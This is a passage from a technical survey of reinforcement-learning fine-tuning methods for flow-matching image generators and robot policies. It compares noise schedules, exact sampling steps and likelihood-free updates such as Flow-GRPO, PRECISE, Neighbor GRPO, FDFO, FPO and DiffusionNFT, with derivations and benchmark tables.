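| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Text rendering | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| PickScore | 23.31 | 24.64 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

Every task score rose and every DeQA score fell, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge as slight reward hacking. On the PickScore task, ImageReward and the aesthetic rating rose too. The Flow-GRPO scores come from the original paper. When Tong and colleagues reran Flow-GRPO, they got 24.02 for PickScore, which would cut DenseGRPO's lead there by about half.

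The results in the table combine two changes, the stepwise rewards and the calibrated noise. In an ablation on PickScore, the stepwise rewards beat Flow-GRPO even with the uniform $a=0.7$, and calibration improved the result further. The stepwise rewards must be accurate, however, and the method did worse than Flow-GRPO when it finished each latent with a single ODE step. Using all the remaining steps worked best but took 19 GPU-hours per 20 training steps, compared with 11 when using a single ODE step.

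### PRECISE: a constant share of extra denoising

Zou and colleagues derived their schedule for PRECISE from an argument about how much work the noise creates for the network. They measure progress by the log signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\lambda_t=\log\frac{(1-t)^2}{t^2},$$

which rises as sampling proceeds. Over a short step $h$, each of the three terms in the SDE changes it by a known amount, to first order:

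| Term | Change in $\lambda$ | Value for $t=0.5$, $h=0.1$, $\sigma_t=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | $+2h/(t(1-t))$ | +0.80 |
| Score correction | $+\sigma_t^2h/t^2$ | +0.196 |
| Fresh noise | $-\sigma_t^2h/t^2$ | −0.196 |

Differentiating $\lambda$ gives the velocity entry. Fresh noise raises the noise variance from $t^2$ to $t^2+\sigma_t^2h$, which gives the last entry. The score correction has to cancel the effect of the fresh noise because together they leave the marginals unchanged.

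The cancellation holds only if the network is right. The score correction asks the network to remove additional noise at every step, and errors in its prediction grow with the amount it has to remove. Zou and colleagues therefore keep this additional denoising at a fixed proportion of the normal denoising:

$$R=\frac{\sigma_t^2h/t^2}{2h/(t(1-t))}=\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}=\text{constant}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sigma_t=\eta\sqrt{\frac t{1-t}},\qquad R=\frac{\eta^2}2.$$

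This is Flow-GRPO's schedule, with $\eta$ in place of $a$. This $\eta$ is $\sqrt2$ times the $\eta$ of Sheng and colleagues. Flow-GRPO uses $\eta=0.7$, which makes the additional denoising about a quarter of the normal amount, while PRECISE uses $\eta=1.5$, which makes it slightly more than the normal amount. With DanceGRPO's constant noise of 0.3, the ratio of additional to normal denoising is 0.005 at $t=0.9$ and 0.41 at $t=0.1$, so by this measure it explores far too little early in sampling and relatively strongly at the end.

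The argument justifies the shape of the schedule but not its level. It also assumes that the same proportion is equally safe at every $t$, and whether that is true would depend on how the network's errors vary along the trajectory. Zou and colleagues chose the level by experiment and found that values around $\sqrt2$ work well.

### The memoryless schedule

The value $\sqrt2$ also has a theoretical justification. Zou and colleagues note that it gives the memoryless schedule of Adjoint Matching, a fine-tuning method by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues. A sampler is memoryless if the finished sample is statistically independent of the starting noise. This matters when training penalises the KL between whole trajectories, as DPOK does. Fine-tuning cannot change the starting noise, so the best policy reweights the possible images by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and normalises the result separately for each start.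 Suppose good images have weight 3 and bad ones weight 1, and the original model draws each kind half the time. If the start has no influence, the optimum is 75% good images. If instead half of the starts lead to a good image 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, reweighting raises these rates to 96% and 25%, an average of only 61%. In an ODE sampler, the start fully determines the image, so reweighting has no effect.

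In continuous time, $\sigma_t=\eta\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ is infinite at $t=1$, so any positive $\eta$ removes the sampler's dependence on its starting noise. At $\eta=\sqrt2$, the sampler is also the exact reversal of the ordinary noising process, so the latents that led to a given image are distributed like that image with noise added. Reweighting changes how often each image occurs but not this relation, so the latents of the optimal fine-tuned model are noised versions of its own images. Flow-matching training on those images would use the same latents, so the model's velocity matches its own score, the ODE and SDE samplers produce the same distribution, and the reward gap is zero. This argument fails at other noise levels, where the path to a given image has a different distribution. It also assumes an ideal optimum with a KL penalty, while many of the training runs discussed here use no penalty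 and stop well before any optimum.

### An exact step for a fixed clean image

More noise also means more discretization error with Euler–Maruyama steps, so PRECISE replaces them. During a step from $t$ to $t'=t-h$ it keeps the estimated clean image $\hat x_0$ fixed and solves the rest of the SDE exactly. Define the noise in a latent at an intermediate time $u$ as

$$n_u=\frac{x_u-(1-u)\,\hat x_0}{u}.$$

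The velocity leaves $n_u$ unchanged. The score correction shrinks it, and fresh noise refills it at a rate that keeps unit variance at one. The fraction that survives the step is

$$\rho=\exp\!\left(-\frac12\int_{t'}^{t}\frac{\sigma_u^2}{u^2}\,\mathrm du\right)=\left(\frac{t'(1-t)}{t(1-t')}\right)^{\eta^2/2},$$

and the update is

$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+t'\rho\,\hat x_1+t'\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\epsilon.$$

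The two noise coefficients combine to exactly $t'$, as in Flow-CPS. Unlike Flow-CPS, however, the sampler follows the SDE in the limit, because $\rho$ approaches 1 as the step shrinks. The formula is gDDIM's, adapted to the straight path.

For the step from $t=0.2$ to 0.1 with $\eta=1.5$, the base of the power is $0.08/0.18=0.444$ and $\rho=0.40$. The latent keeps 0.040 of estimated noise and receives 0.092 of fresh noise.

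Holding $\hat x_0$ fixed is still an approximation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the estimate moved on average 21% as far as the latent within a step. The step's error relative to an Euler–Maruyama step at the same noise level rose from 1.5% early in sampling to 38% near the end, where steps are large compared with the remaining noise.

In the joint training on PickScore, the CLIP score and HPS, PRECISE improved on both earlier samplers, though sometimes by little:

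| PickScore after training | Flow-GRPO | Flow-CPS | PRECISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, 10 steps | 23.24 | 23.67 | 23.75 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, 30 steps | 23.23 | 23.29 | 23.42 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 20 steps | 22.59 | 22.49 | 22.79 |

PRECISE reached the earlier methods' best score on each training reward in 13% to 53% fewer iterations. On ImageReward, which was not a training reward, Flow-GRPO still scored slightly higher than PRECISE in the ten-step runs (1.627 against 1.615). When GenEval was the only reward, PRECISE scored 0.980, Flow-CPS 0.972 and Flow-GRPO 0.969.

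Part of the gain comes from the schedule. Zou and colleagues first gave DanceGRPO the more accurate step, then replaced its constant noise with the new schedule. The second change added 0.49 to PickScore and 0.11 to ImageReward, but it altered both the shape of the schedule and the overall noise level. In a separate sweep on PickScore, values of $\eta$ from 1.0 to 2.0 performed about equally well, while 0.5 and 2.5 did worse.

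### When there are only four steps

Distilled models generate an image in as few as four steps, and each step then covers a wide range of noise levels. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*, accept Flow-CPS's requirement that the total noise be correct, and ask how to divide it between estimated and fresh noise. With $b$ for the coefficient of the estimated noise, the step is

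$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+b\,\hat x_1+\sqrt{t'^2-b^2}\;\epsilon.$$

They choose the $b$ for which a given change in the network's velocity changes the step's distribution least. For a velocity change $\Delta v$, the KL between the old and the new Gaussian is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12\,G^2\,\|\Delta v\|^2,\qquad G=\frac{t(1-t')-(1-t)\,b}{\sqrt{t'^2-b^2}}.$$

A small $G$ also means that importance ratios vary less for the same change in the velocity, so fewer samples run into the clipping limits. More fresh noise widens the Gaussian and lowers $G$ through the denominator. But estimated noise lowers the numerator, because the velocity moves $\hat x_0$ and $\hat x_1$ in ways that partly offset each other in the mean. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives a unique minimum:

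$$b^*=t'\cdot\frac{t'(1-t)}{t(1-t')}.$$

This is the PRECISE step with $\eta=\sqrt2$. Wu and colleagues identify this step as SDE-DPM-Solver++1, the solver Wang and Yu had mentioned, and note that the default code of DDPO and DPOK uses the corresponding step for diffusion models. For very short steps, the criterion agrees with the earlier result that Flow-GRPO's per-step KL is smallest at $a=\sqrt2$.

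Because $G$ still differs between steps, Wu and colleagues also divide each step's policy-gradient loss by $G$ and its KL penalty by $G^2$. They trained a four-step version of Qwen-Image, and a version of the video model Wan2.1 that they had distilled to four steps themselves. Each training trajectory had noise at a single step, and the final model generated with its usual deterministic sampler:

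| Reward | Before training | Flow-GRPO | Flow-CPS | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, HPSv3 alone | 12.17 | 13.62 | 13.90 | 14.05 |
| Images, HPSv3 with CLIP | 12.17 | 13.45 | 13.58 | 13.80 |
| Video, HPSv3-General | 4.13 | 7.29 | 8.15 | 9.24 |
| Video, motion quality | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 2.07 |

The optimal split of the noise probably explains little of the lead on images. Flow-CPS used 0.7 there, its best tested setting. With four equal steps, its KL for a given velocity change would be 26% above the minimum at the first step but only 2% above it at the next two. An ablation supports this. Without the division by $G$ in the policy-gradient loss, the new method scored 13.61 and Flow-CPS 13.69. Five people also compared 20 pairs of images from the two methods and gave the new one 58% of their votes for overall preference, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

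The larger lead on video may be partly due to the baseline's setting. The baseline, Flow-CPS, used a setting of 0.3 for video, which makes the KL 2.7 to 4.9 times the minimum in the four-step example. Wu and colleagues compared several Flow-CPS settings for images but report only this one for video.

The start of sampling also matters more when there are few steps. The version of Flow-GRPO that Wu and colleagues describe adds noise of standard deviation $a$ in the first step, whatever the step's length. If that step goes from 1 to 0.75 with $a=0.7$, the latent keeps the starting noise with a coefficient of 0.505, and its total noise is 15% too high. The optimal step replaces the starting noise completely, as a memoryless sampler should.

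### Noise in robot control

*OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes flow and diffusion models for robot control, where the finished sample is a short sequence of actions. Earlier work by Ren and colleagues combined the denoising steps and the robot's steps in the world into one long decision process, but OGPO separates them. A critic network learns from recorded experience to predict how much future reward an action will bring, and its estimate serves as the final reward of a denoising MDP like DDPO's. Trying an action on a robot is much harder than generating one, which takes only computation, so OGPO can draw many candidate actions for each recorded situation and compare them, much as GRPO compares images for one prompt.

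A flow policy needs added noise here for the same reason as in image generation. ReinFlow, an earlier method, adds Gaussian noise to every flow step. Without a change in the drift, the excess noise ends up in the robot's movements. Patil and colleagues correct the injected noise for bias.

They also found that, midway through training, the variation remaining in the actions was mostly at right angles to the critic's gradient, in directions that barely affect the predicted reward. Training had removed the harmful variation and kept the rest, so the policy could keep exploring without losing much performance. The image samplers above add equal noise in every direction, and their schedules control only the total amount.

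### Why the recommendations differ

On a common scale, where $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ is the full reverse SDE, the studies recommend quite different amounts of noise:

| Study | Kind of step | Levels tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Euler–Maruyama | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.7 is enough |
| Deng and colleagues | Euler–Maruyama | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 is too much at late steps |
| Sheng and colleagues | gDDIM (DDPO runs) | 1.41, 1.70, 2.12 | 1.70 is best for ODE images |
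| Zou and colleagues | exact for fixed $\hat x_0$ | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 work about equally well |
| Wu and colleagues | exact for fixed $\hat x_0$ | – | 1.41 minimises the KL |

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of step used. The two studies that found 0.7 sufficient or excessive used Euler–Maruyama steps, whose error grows with the noise, while the other three used steps that keep the total noise correct. The same nominal level also produces different amounts of actual noise in different methods. In the step from $t=0.2$ to 0.1, Flow-GRPO at 0.7 adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.111, while PRECISE adds 0.057 at the same nominal level and only 0.092 at its default of 1.5. In the step from $t=0.9$ to 0.8, PRECISE at 1.5 adds more than Flow-GRPO at 0.7, 0.73 compared with 0.66. At its default, PRECISE therefore adds more noise early and less noise late than Flow-GRPO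 does at 0.7, a pattern that DenseGRPO's measurements support.

The best noise level for the ODE sampler that people use after training is less clear. Zou and colleagues used the same number of steps for training and evaluation, but they do not specify whether the evaluation images came from the ODE. In the PickScore runs of Sheng and colleagues, the highest of the three noise levels produced the best SDE images and the worst ODE images. The differences were only 0.01 to 0.08 points, but they suggest that tuning the noise on training rewards could favour a level that is too high for ODE sampling.

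## From July 2025: updates that need no SDE likelihoods

Flow-GRPO converts the ODE sampler into an SDE because an ODE step has no usable likelihood. But the missing likelihood rules out only one way of estimating a gradient. Images that the ODE sampler generates from different starting noises still receive different rewards, and those differences contain information about how to change the weights. From mid-2025, researchers found several ways to use that information.

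These methods differ in how much of the denoising MDP they keep. Neighbor GRPO still computes a ratio at every step, though not from the sampler's density. Finite Difference Flow Optimization (FDFO) treats a whole sampling run as one action. Flow policy optimization (FPO) and DiffusionNFT discard the trajectory and train only on finished samples.

### Neighbor GRPO: pulling one trajectory towards another

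He et al. began by reinterpreting the SDE methods. In Flow-GRPO, the recorded latent is roughly the old model's ODE step plus noise, and its log-probability falls as its squared distance from the mean of the current model's step grows. Training therefore pulls the current model's ODE step towards the recorded latent when the sample is good and pushes it away when the sample is bad. Contrastive learning similarly pulls one example, the *anchor*, towards some examples and pushes it away from others.

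This reading leaves out the SDE's drift correction, which He and colleagues consider negligible while the old and new models are close. The difference between the two models' corrections vanishes then, but its gradient does not. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule with $a=0.7$, including this gradient makes the total 24.5% larger. The added gradient points in the same direction as the rest, so it changes only the size of the update and the contrastive reading still holds.

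The noisy points serve only as references, so other ODE trajectories can take their place. In Neighbor GRPO (November 2025), exploration comes from slightly different starting noises for the $G$ images of a group:

$$x_1^{(i)}=\sqrt{1-\sigma_0^2}\;\epsilon^*+\sigma_0\,\delta^{(i)}.$$

The whole group shares the vector $\epsilon^*$, and each image has its own $\delta^{(i)}$. Every starting vector still follows a standard normal distribution, so each image is an ordinary ODE sample without excess noise, and a higher-order solver can generate it.

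For training, He and colleagues pick one trajectory as the anchor and recompute its step with the current weights, which gives $x_t^\theta$. A softmax over distances then replaces the likelihood:

$$\pi_\theta(i)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_t^{(i)}-x_t^\theta\|^2\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(-\|x_t^{(j)}-x_t^\theta\|^2\big)}.$$

They interpret $\pi_\theta(i)$ as the chance that the anchor "leaps" to trajectory $i$, although the sampler never does this. The formula only supplies a ratio between the new and old models, which enters GRPO's clipped objective together with image $i$'s advantage.

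The first update has a simple form. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(i)$ with respect to the anchor is $2\big(x_t^{(i)}-\sum_j\pi_\theta(j)\,x_t^{(j)}\big)$. All ratios equal 1 at this point and the advantages add up to zero, so the second part cancels and the total is

$$2\sum_i\hat A_i\,x_t^{(i)}.$$

The gradient no longer contains a softmax. With two latents at 1.0 and 1.2 and advantages of −1 and +1, it is $2(1.2-1.0)=0.4$, which moves the anchor towards the latent of the better image. For small perturbations, an ODE that starts nearer to the better latent ends nearer to the better image, so this move should raise the reward, and the argument doesn't involve probabilities.

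The surrogate is not the sampler's true density, under which a leap between trajectories has probability zero, so the ratio cannot correct for samples from an outdated model. Clipping the ratio limits how far latents move relative to each other, but not how much the distribution of images changes. He and colleagues argue that leaping approximately preserves the ODE's marginals, but their argument requires the width of the leaps to approach zero. Their formula omits the width parameter, which amounts to fixing it at 0.71 per coordinate. They justify this by noting that the squared distances between image latents are very large. The method keeps the steps and ratios of the denoising MDP, but its actions are leaps that the sampler never makes.

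The method does save computation. One gradient calculation for an anchor serves all 12 images in its group, so a few anchors are enough. In training on HPS alone, two anchors gave a score of 0.370 and four gave 0.379. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS, PickScore and ImageReward together and compared it with the models that the DanceGRPO and MixGRPO developers had released:

| Method | Sampling steps | Seconds per iteration | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward (not trained on) |
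|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 238 | 0.371 | 1.306 | 3.156 |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 238 | 0.366 | 1.604 | 3.257 |
| MixGRPO, fast version | 8 | 129 | 0.343 | 1.409 | 3.148 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 25 | 142 | 0.359 | 1.571 | 3.262 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 8 | 45 | 0.366 | 1.640 | 3.334 |

The eight-step run took about four hours on 32 H800 GPUs. In a test with 46 people, Neighbor GRPO's images won 72% and 61% of comparisons with the two baselines. However, MixGRPO looks weaker here than in its own paper, where an eight-evaluation version with a frozen window took 83 seconds per iteration and reached an ImageReward of 1.624. Against those figures, Neighbor GRPO would still be faster but hardly better. When HPS was the only reward, it tied at 0.379 with BranchGRPO, an SDE method that He and colleagues reproduced. The evidence that Neighbor GRPO trains faster is therefore stronger than the evidence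 that it produces better images.

The starting noises also work best when they are neither too similar nor too different. The HPS score was 0.357 at $\sigma_0=0.1$, 0.379 at 0.5 and 0.364 at 1.0, where the starting noises are independent.

### FDFO: one action per sampling run

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, from March 2026, does not treat each sampling step as a separate action. For each prompt, the sampler generates two images from the same starting noise and adds a little fresh noise during sampling so that the images differ in detail. Let $\Delta x$ be the second image minus the first, and $\Delta R$ the second reward minus the first. The product $\Delta R\,\Delta x$ points from the worse image towards the better one. Training shifts the velocity in this direction at all 40 steps of both runs.

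Before the update, FDFO divides $\Delta x$ by its mean square. If the images are single numbers, 1.0 and 1.5, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.8, the training signal is $0.2\times0.5/0.5^2=0.4$. This is the slope $\Delta R/\Delta x$, a finite-difference estimate of the reward's derivative.

The paper's appendix shows what the update estimates on average. Suppose the two images differ because of a small Gaussian perturbation, with standard deviation $\sigma$, of one latent. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the map from that latent to the finished image. To first order,

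$$\mathbb E[\Delta R\,\Delta x]\approx\sigma^2JJ^\top\nabla\tilde R,$$

where $\tilde R$ is the reward averaged over nearby images. This averaging is why the method works with an object counter. The count itself jumps from three dogs to four, but its average over nearby images changes smoothly as the fourth dog becomes easier to recognise.

The update's weak point is that it applies $\Delta x$, a difference between finished images, to noisy latents. The rest of the sampling run transforms a push made at an early step before it reaches the image. The paper shows that the push still raises the reward on average if the Jacobian of the remaining run is positive semidefinite, which roughly means that it never turns a push by more than 90 degrees. Optimal transport maps have this property, and diffusion flows resemble them in numerical tests but are not identical to them. Neighbor GRPO does not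 need this assumption for small perturbations, because it compares latents from the same step.

### Overshooting and adding noise back

FDFO does not use Flow-GRPO's Euler–Maruyama step. It adapts the stochastic sampler from EDM, a 2022 diffusion framework by Karras and colleagues. To get from $t$ to $t'$, the sampler first takes an ODE step to an even lower time,

$$\tilde t=\frac{t'}{1+\gamma(1-t')},\qquad \tilde x=x_t-(t-\tilde t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t),$$

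and then adds just enough fresh noise to return to $t'$:

$$x_{t'}=\frac{\tilde x+\tilde t\sqrt{\gamma^2+2\gamma}\;\epsilon}{1+\gamma\tilde t}.$$

For the step from 0.2 to 0.1 with $\gamma=0.5$, the sampler overshoots to 0.069. After it adds the noise and rescales, the latent contains 0.067 of estimated noise and 0.075 of fresh noise, which combine to exactly 0.100.

This turns out to be the coefficients-preserving sampler in a different notation. Writing $\tilde x$ in terms of the estimated clean image and noise gives

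$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+\frac{t'}{1+\gamma}\,\hat x_1+t'\sqrt{1-\frac1{(1+\gamma)^2}}\;\epsilon,$$

which is Flow-CPS with $\cos(\eta\pi/2)=1/(1+\gamma)$. The amount of noise is very different, though. FDFO uses $\gamma=0.0025$ and replaces 0.5% of the noise variance at each step, compared with 79% for Flow-CPS at $\eta=0.7$. Over 40 steps this adds up to about 18%.

The FDFO paper also tests perturbing only the starting noise and following the ODE from there, which is how Neighbor GRPO explores. The images lost detail, looked like watercolours and matched the prompts less well. Applying the updates mainly at high noise levels helped considerably. The two methods use different update directions, so this result does not show that Neighbor GRPO's exploration caused the problems.

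No likelihood enters the FDFO update. To keep the model from moving too far between sampling rounds, FDFO computes a substitute ratio. It defines a target velocity $v^*=v_{\text{old}}-\overline{\Delta x}$, where the bar marks the normalised difference, and uses

$$\rho=\exp\!\big(\|v^*-v_{\text{old}}\|^2-\|v^*-v_\theta\|^2\big).$$

A penalty on $(\rho-1)^2$ takes the place of PPO's clipping.

### How much comes from the sampler

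The FDFO team compared their method with Flow-GRPO's official code on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 40 sampling steps for both. They turned off the KL penalty and classifier-free guidance because these could hide differences between the algorithms, and turned off weight averaging because it hurt Flow-GRPO's results. The rewards were PickScore, a score from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, which was asked whether the image matched its caption, and a combination of the two.

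On PickScore, Flow-GRPO reached 23.43 after 1,000 epochs, and FDFO got slightly higher in much less time. On the combined reward, FDFO reached a chosen level 19 times faster in H200 GPU-hours, or 5 times faster when both methods trained with 10 steps. These speed-ups compare elapsed times, and Flow-GRPO's official code takes 75% to 87% longer than its computations require. Using the paper's timings for the computations alone, the speed-ups would be about 11 and 3 times.

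A series of intermediate versions shows where the improvement comes from. The score is prompt alignment on OneIG-Bench, an independent benchmark:

| Version | After 200 epochs | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| with the overshooting sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| and finite-difference updates | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| and a shared starting noise | 81.11 | 83.95 |
| and more prompts per epoch (full FDFO) | 82.13 | 84.25 |

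The second row still uses Flow-GRPO's policy gradient, with one action per step. Changing only the sampler and its noise level accounted for 3.4 points of the 4.7-point improvement in the highest score. The finite-difference update mainly made learning faster. These results suggest that much of Flow-GRPO's disadvantage came from how it adds noise, not from the MDP. However, DiffusionNFT reports no notable advantage from replacing the SDE sampler with a stochastic form of DDIM.

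The exact gradient of a differentiable reward did no better than the finite difference. Using the exact gradient at the finished image gave a highest score of 83.73, while backpropagating it through the whole sampling run gave 68.78.

After long training, Flow-GRPO's images had grid-like patterns that appeared and disappeared between epochs. FDFO's images had no such patterns, but their colours became oversaturated. For the same gain in reward, both methods lost about the same amount of diversity.

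Because FDFO needs only pairs, it can also learn directly from a person. One of its developers compared 3,200 pairs of images over about four hours, without a reward model. The published samples change visibly over 50 rounds of these comparisons, but the experiment had no independent evaluation.

### FPO: a ratio of training losses

Some methods do not use the sampling trajectory at all. McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, introduced FPO in July 2025. It treats the finished sample as the action and replaces the likelihood ratio in PPO with

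$$\hat r=\exp\!\big(L_{\text{old}}(x_0)-L_\theta(x_0)\big).$$

$L_\theta(x_0)$ is the flow-matching loss for one generated sample, averaged over a few random times and noise vectors shared by both models. If an update lowers this loss from 0.50 to 0.45, the ratio is $e^{0.05}=1.05$. Exploration comes from the sampler's randomness, and the starting noise alone is enough.

The formula has a basis in the variational bound that reward-weighted regression also uses. With a suitable weighting over noise levels, the loss is minus this bound, plus a constant. Let $D$ be the gap between the true log-likelihood and the bound. Then the exact loss ratio is

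$$r=\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_0)}\;\exp(D_{\text{old}}-D_\theta).$$

Raising $r$ for a good sample makes the sample more likely or tightens the bound, and McAllister and colleagues welcome both. For a bad sample, though, training lowers $r$, which can loosen the bound without changing the likelihood. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), which works with FPO, therefore calls the ratio a surrogate.

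Using few noise draws also biases the ratio upwards. If two draws give loss differences of +0.2 and −0.2, the average difference is zero and the ratio should be 1. But the ratios computed from each draw alone are 1.22 and 0.82, which average 1.02. McAllister and colleagues argue that the gradient still has the right direction on average. This holds exactly for the first update, when all ratios equal 1. Later, the ratio and the gradient it multiplies depend on the same draw, so the gradient's average direction can shift.

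They tested FPO on ten simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. They implemented and tuned DPPO, which applies PPO to a denoising MDP, as a baseline. FPO's mean reward was 759 (standard error 45), compared with 653 (84) for DPPO and 668 (66) for an ordinary Gaussian policy. FPO outperformed both on eight of the ten tasks. Raising FPO's clip range from 0.05 to 0.2 cut its mean reward to 526, a drop larger than its lead over either of the other methods.

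When McAllister and colleagues used FPO to fine-tune a pretrained image model, training was unstable and sensitive to classifier-free guidance. They attribute this to repeated training on the model's own outputs and consider it a general problem for reinforcement learning on images. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) introduces FPO++, a revised version for real robots.

### DiffusionNFT: learning from good and bad images

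*DiffusionNFT*, published in September 2025, also trains on finished samples, and it does work on images. It generates a group of images for each prompt with any sampler, converts each reward $R$ into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and stores only the images and these numbers:

$$r=\frac12+\frac12\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

The constant $Z$ sets the scale. Training then adds new noise to each image, as in ordinary flow matching, so the correct velocity is $v=\epsilon-x_0$. The loss is

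$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[r\,\|v_\theta^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v_\theta^--v\|^2\Big],$$

$$v_\theta^+=(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v_\theta^-=(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta.$$

For $\beta=1$, $v_\theta^+$ is the new velocity and $v_\theta^-$ is its reflection through the old velocity. Training fits the new velocity to good images and the reflection to bad ones, which pushes the new velocity away from the bad images.

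Writing $d=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$ and multiplying out gives, for a single noisy image,

$$\|v_{\text{old}}-v\|^2+2\beta(2r-1)\,(v_{\text{old}}-v)^\top d+\beta^2\|d\|^2.$$

The first term is constant. The second is the usual flow-matching gradient weighted by $2r-1$, which is the clipped advantage. The third is a quadratic penalty on departure from the old velocity, which limits how far bad images can push the model. FPO's first update has the same form, apart from how the two methods scale rewards and weight noise levels. FPO restrains later updates by clipping a ratio, whereas DiffusionNFT uses the quadratic penalty.

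Averaging over all images that could have led to the same noisy latent and setting the derivative to zero gives the optimum,

$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+\frac2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(r,v\mid x_t).$$

The velocity shifts in the direction associated with high rewards. The paper proves an equivalent result and compares this shift to classifier-free guidance, with good and bad images in place of predictions with and without the prompt.

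The paper also claims that training on the forward noising process keeps the model's velocity consistent with a valid distribution, which policy gradients do not guarantee. But the optimum can violate this consistency. In the example with data at −1 and +1, let +1 have $r=1$ and −1 have $r=0$. For a latent of 0.25 at $t=0.5$, the covariance is −0.786, so with $\beta=1$ the velocity changes from −0.424 to −2.00. The estimated clean value is then $0.25+0.5\times2.00=1.25$, although no data point exceeds 1. For larger latents the estimate falls back towards 1. A true conditional mean never falls as the latent rises, so no distribution has this velocity. In practice the old model changes throughout training, so the network may never get near this optimum.

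DiffusionNFT uses neither the denoising MDP nor importance ratios. After each round, it moves the old model's weights part of the way towards the new ones. Replacing the old model fully each time made training fast at first and then unstable. Rewards collapsed almost immediately without the second half of the loss, which uses the bad images.

### DiffusionNFT against Flow-GRPO

DiffusionNFT reports training 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in elapsed time across four tasks. These experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one reward at a time, mostly with Flow-GRPO's settings. On GenEval, the model's score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 iterations of DiffusionNFT, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The main text does not specify who ran Flow-GRPO for these comparisons.

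The two methods in this comparison also differ in their use of classifier-free guidance. Flow-GRPO trained with guidance and started from 0.63, while DiffusionNFT trained without it, which explains DiffusionNFT's low starting score. Guidance requires two network evaluations per step, so some of the speed-up comes from dropping it. But Flow-GRPO cannot drop guidance without lowering its score. A version without it reached only 0.84 in the 2026 comparison by Yang, Zhang and colleagues.

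A second experiment trained one model on five rewards (GenEval, text rendering, PickScore, the CLIP score and HPS) for 1,700 iterations. The Flow-GRPO rows come from three official models, each trained on one reward:

| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | ImageReward (not trained on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
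| Flow-GRPO, GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO, text rendering | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT, five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 1.49 |

A single DiffusionNFT model nearly matches or beats each specialised model on its own task. The table does not show how well Flow-GRPO would do with the same five rewards.

The most direct evidence about SDE sampling is an ablation that kept DiffusionNFT's loss and changed only the sampler that generated the training images. ODE samples gave better results than SDE samples, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to noise. A second-order ODE solver did slightly better still on GenEval. In July 2026, *MeanFlowNFT* extended DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over an interval and are therefore suited to sampling in very few steps.

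### What the SDE route still offers

An SDE sampler draws each step from a Gaussian whose density can be computed exactly. The importance ratio is therefore exact for the discretised sampler, however poorly that sampler approximates the continuous SDE. The policy gradient estimate is also unbiased for the sampler that generated the data, without assuming small perturbations, a well-behaved Jacobian or a tight variational bound. Flow-CPS loses this exactness because it drops the variance from its log-probability and so no longer uses the true density.

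ODE likelihoods are not an easy alternative. PolicyFlow, a method from Nahim and colleagues, uses the density of the ODE's final sample, but it has to estimate the divergence of the velocity field by random projection.

The second advantage is that each step has a closed-form KL divergence. Summing these divergences over a run gives DPOK's bound on the KL between finished samples. Flow-DPPO also relies on them to determine which updates to block. McAllister and colleagues list the lack of KL estimation among FPO's limitations.

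FDFO can add a penalty on the squared difference between the new and original velocities, and in its developers' tests this preserved diversity about as well as it did for Flow-GRPO. The penalty is not a KL divergence between ODE samplers, and it weights velocity changes equally at every $t$, while Flow-GRPO's per-step KL weights late changes far more heavily.

Both guarantees, the exact ratios and the KL bound, apply to the stochastic sampler used in training. They don't apply directly to images later generated with the ODE.
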